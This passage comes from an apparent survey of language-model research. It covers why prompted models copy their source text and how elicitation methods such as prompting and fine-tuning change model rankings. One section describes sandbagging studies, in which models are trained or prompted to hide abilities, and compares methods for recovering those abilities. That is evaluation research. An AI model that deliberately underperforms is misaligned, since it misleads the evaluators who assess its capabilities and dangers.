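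1. They wrote a series of random tokens ending in "waxwing", then repeated the series as far as the "w". A model that copies should now predict "ax".
2. They made a second prompt with different tokens in the first half, so that there was nothing to copy.
3. They ran the model on the first prompt and recorded one head's output at the token just before the final "w".
4. They inserted that output at the same place in the second prompt and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose.

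At that position, a head that copies one token at a time can make only "w" likelier. If a head also makes "ax" likelier, it is probably copying the whole word. The researchers found token heads with a similar test that used random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

The two rankings overlapped little. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to the first part of the word, which the model will output next, while its concept heads attend to the end of the word.

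The researchers then switched off the top heads of each kind, by replacing their outputs with average values, and gave the model lists of ten words to copy or transform. These are the results for Llama-2-7b, a base model:

| Task | Token heads off | Concept heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Largely unaffected | Clearly worse |

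The model can still copy English words after either change because it can use either route to copy them. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 gave similar results. In Pythia, an older model trained on much less text, the effect of switching off the token heads was less clear.

In the experiment most relevant to simplification, Feucht and colleagues showed Llama-2-7b a whole sentence twice, to encourage copying, and had it continue. The intact model reproduced the sentence exactly, but with 32 token heads switched off, it paraphrased. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", "in many cases" became "many times", and "not without pleasure" disappeared. Llama 3, treated the same way, rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension, which builds the same list more compactly.

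These models had not learned anything new, so they must already have been able to express the same content in other words, but exact copying had hidden this ability. This makes it more plausible that when a prompted model returns its input, it could have rewritten it instead.

The evidence has gaps, though. The paraphrases are examples, and Feucht and colleagues did not measure how often they occur. They chose 32 heads because that number worked well, and switching off many more can stop the model from copying at all. A paraphrase is also not necessarily simpler. The altered sentence about the comments, for example, kept both "opalescent light" and "fiery orb". Researchers have studied these heads in models that process input and output in a single stream, but BART and the other models in Cohen and colleagues' study process the source with a separate part of the network, so they may copy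 by a different mechanism.

Copying heads alone also can't explain why the prompt matters. If both routes are always available, something must determine which one controls the output, and Feucht and colleagues' translation experiments suggest what that could be. They took the output of the concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". When they instead transferred the output of another group, function vector heads, the meaning of the word stayed the same but its language changed.

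Some attention heads carry the content, and others, called function vector heads, carry information about the task. Switching off the function vector heads significantly hurt performance on tasks that required more than exact copying. A weak or confusing prompt may have a milder version of the same effect, leaving little to keep the model from copying the prompt's words.

### Contextual entrainment and repetition

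Copying can also start without a matching phrase. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that any token in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output, even if it is unrelated to the question. They call this contextual entrainment.

One test used the prompt "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", with or without a distraction in front: a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word, such as "Promotion". Without the distraction, the probability of the distracting word was usually between 0.001% and 0.1%. Adding the distraction could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, including one with instruction tuning. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

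Unlike an induction head, entrainment doesn't depend on an earlier copy of the current token, so it could help a model start copying before there is anything to match. It would also favour "profound" over "big" when a model simplifies a text, only because "profound" is in the source.

Entrainment is too weak to explain whole copied sentences by itself. A word whose probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1% will still almost never appear. Entrainment also doesn't favour any particular order, so on its own it would produce scattered source words, with high coverage but low density. The news summaries that Zhang and colleagues got from instruction-tuned GPT-3 had high coverage and high density, which fits induction better.

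Niu and colleagues identified the heads responsible by training a switch for each head to suppress the distraction while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, they switched off 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Before this, a distracting word ranked about 38th on average among the model's candidates for the next token. With the heads off, it ranked about 1,290th, close to its rank of 1,757th with no distraction. Accuracy on small translation and spelling tasks fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

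Different kinds of question involved different, partly overlapping sets of heads, so a set that suppresses entrainment in questions about capitals may suppress it much less in simplification tasks.

Repetition is a related problem, in which a model keeps copying its own earlier output. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, looked for individual neurons that become more active once a text starts to repeat. They compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before and after that point, then switched off the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose activity increased most.

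Researchers tested how switching off parts of a model affects simple pattern recognition. After ten demonstrations, the model had to say whether a string such as "XHXH" followed a pattern. Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers cut the share of patterns it recognized by up to 60%. Switching them off in the middle layers reduced repetitive writing with only a small loss in recognition. Switching off three or more induction heads did much more damage, cutting recognition on the letter tasks by more than 75%.

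A developer who wanted less copying would face a similar trade-off, because the heads that copy from a prompt also help the model use its demonstrations. The results for the middle layers suggest that copying can be partly separated from the use of demonstrations. However, Doan and colleagues studied only how models repeat their own words, which may not be the same process as copying a source sentence.

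### Uncertainty about the task

The third explanation is that the prompt is ambiguous. A line that begins "Simplify:" could come from a worksheet with the answer below it, or from a page that repeats each sentence before discussing it. If the model gives the second kind of page a high probability, it will copy the sentence.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put this idea into mathematical form. To predict how a document continues, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. Their example is a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The likeliest source is a set of short biographies, so the next word should be her nationality. In general,

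P(output | prompt) = Σ over tasks P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

This formula combines the predictions for each possible task, giving more weight to tasks that the prompt makes more probable. Xie and colleagues use "concept" where the formula has "task".

They proved that, with enough demonstrations, the most likely output under this formula becomes the best possible answer. The main condition is that the demonstrations distinguish the intended task clearly enough from the others. This holds even though a list of unrelated demonstrations looks unlike ordinary text. As expected, small networks that they trained on artificial documents got better with more and longer demonstrations. In some settings, these networks did better with no demonstrations than with a few, as mT0 did in translation.

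The proof assumes that simple random processes generate all documents, which is far from true of the web. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models.

Suppose the task can only be copying or rewriting, and the instruction alone leaves odds of 9 to 1 in favour of copying. Each demonstration shows a sentence and a simpler version, and is five times as likely if the task is rewriting as if it is copying. If the demonstrations are independent, each one multiplies the odds of rewriting by five. After three demonstrations, the odds of copying are 9 to 125, which is a probability of 9 ÷ 134, or about 7%.

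That doesn't mean the model will copy 7% of the time. It depends on decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text. If the task is copying, only one output is right. If it is rewriting, many are, and they share the probability between them. Suppose the best single rewrite gets 5% of the probability for rewriting:

| Demonstrations | Odds, copying to rewriting | Probability of the copy | Probability of the best rewrite | Likeliest single output |
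|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.5% | The copy |
| 1 | 9 to 5 | 64% | 1.8% | The copy |
| 2 | 9 to 25 | 26% | 3.7% | The copy |
| 3 | 9 to 125 | 7% | 4.7% | The copy |
| 4 | 9 to 625 | 1.4% | 4.9% | The rewrite |

With three demonstrations, a program that always returns the most likely output would still copy every time, while one that samples outputs according to their probabilities would copy about 7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues used beam search, which favours the most likely output, so their copying rates may be much higher than the models' probability of copying.

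The same arithmetic suggests how copying could reinforce itself. Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of rewriting, and that a rewrite would keep each source word with a probability of 0.6. If the output begins with the source's first five words, the odds for rewriting fall to 9 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.7 to 1. Copying is now the more likely task, which makes the source's sixth word more likely to come next. A first word that differs from the source would instead raise the odds for rewriting.

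Fine-tuning changes the starting odds of rewriting versus copying. After training on thousands of pairs in which "Simplify:" leads to a rewrite, the odds might be 99 to 1 for rewriting before the model sees any demonstrations. This is an inference from the account by Xie and colleagues, who analysed prompts, not fine-tuning. Training can instead shift the odds towards copying, as preference training did with GPT-2 when raters favoured copied summaries. Fine-tuning also changes what the model writes when it does rewrite.

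Of the three explanations, this one best predicts the effects of prompts. It explains why Flan-T5 copied more when the instruction stressed preserving details, and why demonstrations help so much in translation. With one demonstration, the share of BLOOM's English-to-Hindi outputs left in English fell from 19.0% to 1.9%. If that share is taken as the probability of the wrong task, the demonstration cut its odds by a factor of about 12.

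But demonstrations don't always reduce copying. In Cohen and colleagues' study, Flan-T5-large copied 32% of the ASSET sentences with three demonstrations and 26% with the single word "Simplify:". The model's instruction tuning may have included similar short prompts, or the demonstrations may have been unlike the test sentences. The Bayesian account can accommodate either possibility, which is a weakness, because nobody observes the odds directly and it's easy to choose values afterward that fit almost any result.

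### Copying exactly is a separate ability

Even leading models sometimes fail to copy text accurately when asked, although models often return their input when they shouldn't. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, told GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three made errors on a substantial fraction of the inputs, even though the inputs were well within the lengths the models can read. On longer inputs, accuracy often fell well below 50%.

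The researchers chose these inputs to be difficult, with many repeated passages. Their explanation is that the models copy by matching the last few tokens to an earlier place in the text, much as an induction head does. In "0110 0110 0111", the sequence "011" is followed by 0 twice and by 1 once, so matching "011" isn't enough to predict the next digit.

One test used strings of 1,000 tokens, made by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens and then changing some tokens at random. All three models copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on copying two-symbol strings did not solve the problem.

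Veitsman and colleagues found the same weakness in more natural text. Their models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly but made errors in 500-token paragraphs of scrambled Latin. The errors mostly began at tokens that appeared more than once in the paragraph and were followed by different text in different places.

Wen and colleagues' remedy, 2D-RoPE, changes how the model represents position. Most current models encode the distance between two tokens as if the text were one long line, so to copy the kth token of a string, a model has to look back a distance that depends on the string's length. 2D-RoPE gives each token a row and a column, and starts a new row at each line break. If the input is on one line and the output on the next, the token to copy is always in the same column, or a fixed number of columns away.

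One-layer models with 2D-RoPE, trained only to copy, copied perfectly even when strings were up to 1,000 times longer than those in training. Language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were also pretrained with 2D-RoPE. After fine-tuning, they copied better than models with the usual position encoding and did about as well on common-sense questions.

These errors hardly matter for simplification. A typical sentence is short and repeats few words, so a model can easily copy it by matching. But the errors support the view that large models copy this way, and they suggest a further test. If a prompted model copies a source sentence by matching, its errors should cluster at repeated words. For example, after the first "of the", it might jump to whatever follows the second.

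Godey and Artzi approached copying from the other side and tried to make it easier. They found that ordinary models fail a simple artificial copying task when the vocabulary is large, and they attribute this partly to the output layer, which has to represent every possible next token with a much smaller set of numbers. Their copy-paste models have an extra component that points to earlier positions in the text:

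P(next token v) = (1 − λ) × P_usual(v) + λ × P_copy(v)

P_copy(v) is the total weight the copying component gives to the earlier positions where v occurs. For each new token, the model sets λ, the weight on copying, between 0 and 1. If the usual prediction gives "profound" a probability of 0.1, the copying component gives it 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.5. When nothing in the text is worth copying, λ can fall close to zero.

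The researchers pretrained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the component. The copy-paste models predicted text better at every size, including tokens they did not copy. After instruction tuning, the 1.7-billion-parameter versions scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average in mathematics, coding and following instructions. They also relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the component did part of those heads' work.

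Being better at copying therefore seems to help a language model overall. Such a model wouldn't necessarily copy more often when asked to rewrite, since it may also be better at deciding when to copy. Researchers can read off λ at each step, so these models could provide a more direct measure of copying than a comparison of the finished texts.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

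None of the experiments on attention heads asked a model to simplify a sentence, and Cohen and colleagues did not look inside their models. The link between these heads and the copying that Cohen and colleagues found is therefore still an inference. The evidence against BART's training objective is also correlational, because BART differs from T5 and Pegasus in other ways too.

That last problem is fairly simple to solve. Lewis and colleagues trained several models of about the same size on the same books and Wikipedia articles. One learned to restore whole passages, and another to write only the missing part. They compared the models after fine-tuning. Prompting both with "Simplify:" and counting how often each copies its input would show how much the training objective affects copying.

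One way to test why chat models copy is to switch off their token heads and look at what they write instead. If the prompt had made the task clear and the token heads had overridden it, the new outputs should be simplifications. If the task was unclear, they should be loose paraphrases that are no easier to read, like those from Llama-2-7b. A drop in copying alone would be weak evidence for either explanation, because a model probably needs those heads to copy a sentence exactly, whatever made it copy.

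A fuller experiment would take one instruction-tuned model that copies often, such as the Llama 3.2 model that kept returning Spanish sentences, and make three changes separately:

| Change | If copying heads override a clear task | If the task is unclear | If decoding favours the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the token heads | Simplifications | Paraphrases that are no simpler | Simplifications |
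| Add three demonstrations of rewriting | Little change | Much less copying | Copying may continue |
| Sample instead of taking the likeliest output | Little change | Copying continues at a high rate | Much less copying |

Switching off the same number of other attention heads would test whether the first result was due to general damage. A useful control for the second result would be to give the model three demonstrations in which the output repeats the input. If the model is inferring the task, these should increase copying, even though they contain about as much text as the demonstrations of rewriting.

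A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can answer the third question without generating new outputs, by calculating how likely the model is to return the source sentence word for word. If that probability is only a few percent and beam search still returns the copy, much of the copying comes from the decoding method.

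## How the elicitation method changes comparisons between models

Suppose model A scores 60 on a task when prompted and 80 after fine-tuning, while model B scores 70 and 75. B is better when prompted and A is better after fine-tuning, and both results can be correct.

The order reverses because A has the larger elicitation gap when prompted. If 80 and 75 are the best possible scores, A falls 20 points short of its best and B only 5. For any method,

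A's lead over B = (A's best score − B's best score) − (A's gap − B's gap)

With prompting, A's lead is the difference between the two models' best scores minus the difference between their gaps (how far each model scores below its best), which is (80 − 75) − (20 − 5) = −10. The method makes no difference to A's lead only if the two gaps are equal. In practice nobody knows the best scores, so from A's fine-tuned score we can conclude only that its gap with prompting is at least 20.

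"More capable" can therefore mean at least three things:

- Performance as deployed is the score users would get from the model as they receive it. If they will only prompt it, B is better.
- Performance after equal preparation is the score once both models have had the same training for the task. Here A is better.
- The ceiling is the most that any method can get from a model. Suppose a better prompt would raise the fine-tuned B to 85 but do nothing for A. B would then have the higher ceiling, although A did better after equal preparation.

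A company choosing a chat model for its staff needs to know how well each model performs when prompted, while a team choosing a model to fine-tune needs to know how well each performs after fine-tuning. Someone checking whether a model has a dangerous ability most needs to know the best performance that any elicitation method can get from it.

### Training every model before testing it

Comparisons between models can change a great deal once the models are equally prepared for the task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

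"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" suggests that newer models may have done better partly because their pretraining data looked more like the benchmarks. Some developers had added instruction data to pretraining, and others had chosen their data mixture by checking benchmark scores. The paper calls this training on the test task. It isn't cheating, because the model need not have seen any of the test questions.

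They first gave every model five demonstrations and fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

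Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks. On average, a model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking. The largest moves were 21 and 16 places, respectively.

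The GSM8K result has another possible explanation. Training on six hundred thousand problems could teach a model a good deal of mathematics, so the older models may have learned skills the newer ones already had. Equal scores after that much training don't show that the models were equally good before it.

The MMLU result is easier to interpret, because changing the question format had the same effect as fine-tuning. In the usual format, the model sees four lettered answers and picks a letter. In the cloze format, it sees only the question, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. With cloze questions, the newer models had no significant lead on MMLU, or on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally use that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote ARC and HellaSwag as lettered questions, the newer models led by about as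 much as on standard MMLU. Fine-tuning on the MMLU training questions removed that lead. The newer models were evidently better at answering lettered questions, which doesn't mean they knew more.

### Agreement between benchmarks

If equal preparation removes accidental differences between models, rankings from different benchmarks should agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples, and compared the resulting rankings with those from zero-shot prompting.

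They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Two benchmarks agree on a pair of models if the same model does better on both. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs they agree on − pairs they disagree on) ÷ all pairs

The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 with prompting to 0.76 after fine-tuning, which means that two benchmarks disagreed on about 24% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 12% afterward. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even benchmarks for the same skill had often disagreed before fine-tuning. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

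Agreement alone doesn't prove the new rankings are right, since heavy training could produce the same wrong order on every benchmark. A separate test makes this less likely. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted new text from 2025, using perplexity, where lower is better. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. The fine-tuned rankings therefore reflect something already true of the base models. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51. The researchers expected this because instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

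The improvement may be smaller in other settings. The prompts had no demonstrations, which puts base models at a disadvantage, so adding demonstrations alone might have raised agreement. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Nearly all the remaining benchmarks were multiple-choice, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

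### Choosing the preparation

Equal preparation requires someone to choose the training data, and that choice can change a model's score a lot. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on one set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They tested only one model this way, so the result doesn't show how often the choice of data would change a ranking.

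Their alternative needs only one labelled example:

1. The model answers a single question many times, and reinforcement learning makes its correct answers more likely.
2. The model answers each benchmark question 32 times without being told the right answer. Reinforcement learning makes its most common answer more likely, whether or not that answer is right.
3. The researchers test the model on the benchmark.

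The second step trains on the test questions but doesn't use their answers. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, accuracy was almost the same on both halves. Using a different question as the single labelled example changed the accuracy by less than a point.

Researchers applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and to versions that others had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. Once all the models had received the same preparation, the lead almost disappeared. Differences between the published tests may account for some of the original 27 points.

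One exception, a version trained on the outputs of the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. That training probably added some ability, while much of the other versions' training seems to have taught the model how to approach this kind of test.

The method works poorly when correct answers can take many forms, as in programming, because the most common output is then a poor indicator of correctness. Text simplification has the same problem, and the method would teach a model that usually copies its input to copy more.

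### The objection that users don't fine-tune

Most users never fine-tune a model, so a ranking based on fine-tuned models may not help them. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did no further training, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. If a newer model is better at following the format of a question, its users benefit, whatever the reason for the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as they are is the right way to judge whether they are ready to use. But they argue that no benchmark matches a user's task exactly, so users need a ranking that carries over to other tasks, and that many models go through some adaptation before use. The first point is fair, but a ranking of fine-tuned models can carry over well to other tasks and still be wrong for prompted models. If model B does better than model A with every prompt its users will write,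 A's higher score after fine-tuning is no reason to choose A.

Preparing models equally before testing them is more useful for explaining why one does better than another. Recent base models seemed much more accurate for a given amount of pretraining computation when models were not equally prepared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that equal preparation reduced this improvement to about a sixth of its apparent size. Newer models still had a practical advantage. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, using a similar amount of pretraining computation, and is much cheaper to run.

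If a leaderboard tests models as they are, a developer can move up by training on similar tasks, which gives competitors a reason to do the same. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats this as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could gain by changing its strategy alone. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proofs assume idealized developers, so real ones may behave differently.

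### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some tasks, small models do no better than guessing, and accuracy starts to rise only once models reach a certain size or amount of training. Researchers call this emergence. It makes new abilities hard to predict, because every model below the threshold gets about the same score.

Fine-tuning lowers the amount of pretraining a model needs to beat guessing on MMLU. When prompted, the older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study needed about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they needed about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, one-seventeenth as many, which is the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Their scores also rose more smoothly with pretraining computation.

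Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this shift to predict when larger models would succeed with a prompt:

1. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining. When prompted, these did about as well as guessing.
2. They fine-tuned each version on different amounts of task data, often as little as a few hundred examples.
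3. For each amount of data, they estimated how low the pretraining loss had to be before accuracy started to rise.
4. They extended the trend down to the handful of examples that would be in a prompt.

The relationship between accuracy and pretraining loss L is

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where A is the slope, B is the score before any improvement and E is the threshold. The threshold depends on the number of training examples D:

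E = k × (log D)^α + C

The remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. Suppose α is 1 and accuracy starts to rise at a loss of 2.1 with 10,000 examples and at 2.0 with 1,000. Each tenfold cut in data then lowers the threshold by 0.1, so prompting with 10 demonstrations should start to work at a loss of 1.8.

Snell and colleagues checked their predictions against larger models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. For MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict it from models trained with about a quarter of the pretraining computation needed to reach the threshold, but for the other two benchmarks they needed models trained with about half.

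They also tried a hard programming benchmark, on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of problems when prompted. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to start improving, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size.

A sudden improvement with prompting is therefore weak evidence that the ability appeared suddenly. The threshold comes earlier after fine-tuning, but that doesn't prove the ability was there all along. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused.

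### Small models and task demands

A test also requires abilities other than the one it is meant to measure, such as understanding the instructions or choosing a letter. These extra requirements, called task demands, can make a small model look less capable than it is, because it may have the knowledge but fail to meet them.

On multiple-choice questions, smaller models are especially prone to picking answer A whatever the question, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. When prompted, Pythia models of every size did about as well as guessing on MMLU, so larger size seemed not to help. After fine-tuning, their scores improved with scale about as fast as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, two families that had looked far better when prompted.

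Wang and Heckel found a similar effect on a medical benchmark that involves diagnosing illnesses from patients' histories and test results. A Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 21.9% before their two-step preparation, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% after it. MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached about the same accuracy as human doctors.

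These gains are unlikely to come from new medical knowledge, because the models received only one labelled case. Without the first step, though, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Its most common answer had been wrong too often, and training on it made the model worse.

Task demands explain only part of the difference between small and large models. After the same preparation, the small Gemma model still scored more than 40 points below MedGemma.

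### When a better prompt helps only one model

Giving every model the same prompt can favour one of them. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on GSM8K with three prompts. The first contained only the problem, and the second also asked the model to think step by step. The third told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", to use only the numbers in the problem, and not to use common sense from outside it.

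| Accuracy on the same 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% |
| Strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% |

The strict rules gave the best result for the two weaker models but not for GPT-5. Khan calls this the "Prompting Inversion". GPT-5's measured lead over GPT-4o also depends on the prompt. It is 9 points with the problem alone, 6 with the step-by-step prompt and zero with the strict rules.

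Khan's explanation is that the rules stop weaker models from making unjustified assumptions but make GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's one-year-old phone, which normally means it is two years old. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 added two years to the one and got three.

The evidence for the reversal is weak. GPT-4o's gain from the strict rules over the step-by-step prompt comes from four problems. Khan ran each problem only once with each prompt, and tested only GPT-5 on the full benchmark. In that test, GPT-5 scored 94.00% with the strict rules and 96.36% with the step-by-step prompt on 1,317 problems. It made 31 more errors with the strict rules, so there is better evidence that the rules hurt GPT-5 than that they helped GPT-4o. However, GPT-5 did no worse with the strict rules than when given the problem alone.

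A grammar-correction prompt optimized for Gemini more than halved Qwen3-8B's score. Instead of giving every model the same prompt, a fairer comparison would give each the same budget for finding one, such as the same number of candidates and the same validation examples.

### Abilities that a model hides

So far, the models have scored badly because the test didn't suit them. A model can also score badly because someone has made it hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. They build such models to test elicitation methods, since they then know the ability is there.

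In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues used password-locked models, which are trained to answer well when the prompt contains a certain password and badly when it doesn't. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared elicitation methods on these models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) and added a second kind, which they call circuit-broken.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested several methods on both kinds, without using the password. They tried prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer, and noise injection, which means adding small random changes to all the weights. They also tried five demonstrations, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Their own method finds the attention heads whose activity changes most when a model underperforms, and trains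 a small adjustment to only those heads.

The table gives accuracy for locked versions of two Mistral models, one base and one instruction-tuned.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five demonstrations | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise injection | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
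| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

These figures are accuracies, so they rank the methods but don't show what share of the hidden ability each one recovered. On the password-locked models, five demonstrations did far better than either kind of ordinary fine-tuning. This is surprising because Niyigaba and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a strong method that needs only a few correct examples. On the circuit-broken base model, demonstrations did badly, while prefilling and fine-tuning worked well. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods could have missed much of the ability in at least one model.

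In a simpler test, the researchers also left the weights alone and prompted four ordinary models to underperform. This table gives their accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Mistral (24B) | Qwen3 (32B) | GPT-OSS (20B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 27.3% | 47.3% | 16.5% |
| Prefilling | 30.8% | 67.8% | 42.3% | 27.8% |
| Five demonstrations | 15.6% | 73.0% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
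| Noise injection | 33.0% | 56.5% | 45.9% | 40.7% |
| LoRA | 64.9% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 74.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.1% | 63.6% | 62.4% | – |
| Adjusting selected heads | 71.4% | 70.3% | 63.7% | 76.8% |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the elicitation method. Llama is last with no elicitation and first after LoRA, while Qwen3 is first with five demonstrations and last after LoRA. Fine-tuning was also unstable. Across five runs, the standard deviation for Qwen3 was about 19 points with full fine-tuning and 1.3 points with the selected heads. A single run could therefore badly understate what Qwen3 can do.

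All of these models underperformed because researchers had told or trained them to, and the tests were multiple-choice. A model that learned to underperform without researchers intending it might respond differently. The head-based method also requires access to the model's internal activity and examples of its honest answers, so an outside tester who can only send prompts could not use it.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

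In the experiments on hidden abilities, it is less of a concern that fine-tuning might teach a new ability. Niyigaba and colleagues also switched off the selected heads without any training. Combined with five demonstrations, this raised Llama 3.3's accuracy from 20.0% to 47.1%. Switching off heads can hardly teach a model the answers to exam questions, so the model must already have had much of that knowledge.

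For most models, nobody knows in advance whether the ability is there. One clue is how much the model has to learn from the training data before its score improves. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines a way to measure this. Roughly, the measure adds up the model's prediction error on each new training answer before the model learns from it, then subtracts the error the final model would still make. The result is in bits, and a developer can calculate it from ordinary training records.

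On four-option questions, a model that is guessing needs 2 bits to encode each right answer. Suppose a well-trained model needs 0.2 bits.

- If the first model only misunderstood the format, one example might be enough to fix it. The excess is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits.
- If it has to learn the subject, its cost might fall steadily from 2 bits to 0.2 over 1,000 examples. The average excess is 0.9 bits per example, or 900 bits in total.

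*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough to reach much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, too few to store much new knowledge, could close up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fine-tuned models.

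By this standard, the single labelled case in the medical experiment looks like elicitation, while the 600,000 mathematics problems used to prepare models for GSM8K could easily have involved teaching. But the number of examples isn't enough to distinguish the two, because a model may learn all it needs from the first few and gain nothing from the rest. The measure therefore counts information instead of examples.

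If a few examples are enough to unlock a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune the model, or perhaps just write a better prompt, may unlock it too. A low score with one prompt is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the ability appears only after extensive training on specialist data, the original model poses less risk, and much of the danger depends on who has the data.

### What a report of a comparison should state

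A reader can't tell which of the three kinds of performance a score measures unless the report describes how the researchers got it. The most useful details are these:

- **Prompts.** The report should print the full prompt for each model, including any demonstrations. It should also give the number of prompts tried and the data used to choose between them.
- **Training data.** Readers need the number of examples, their source and how closely they resemble the test. If possible, the researchers should repeat the training with a second dataset, since the choice of data can move a score by more than the difference between two models.
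- **Effort.** This covers the number of training runs, the settings tried and the computation spent on each model. A comparison between a carefully tuned model and one that got a single attempt mostly measures the difference in effort.
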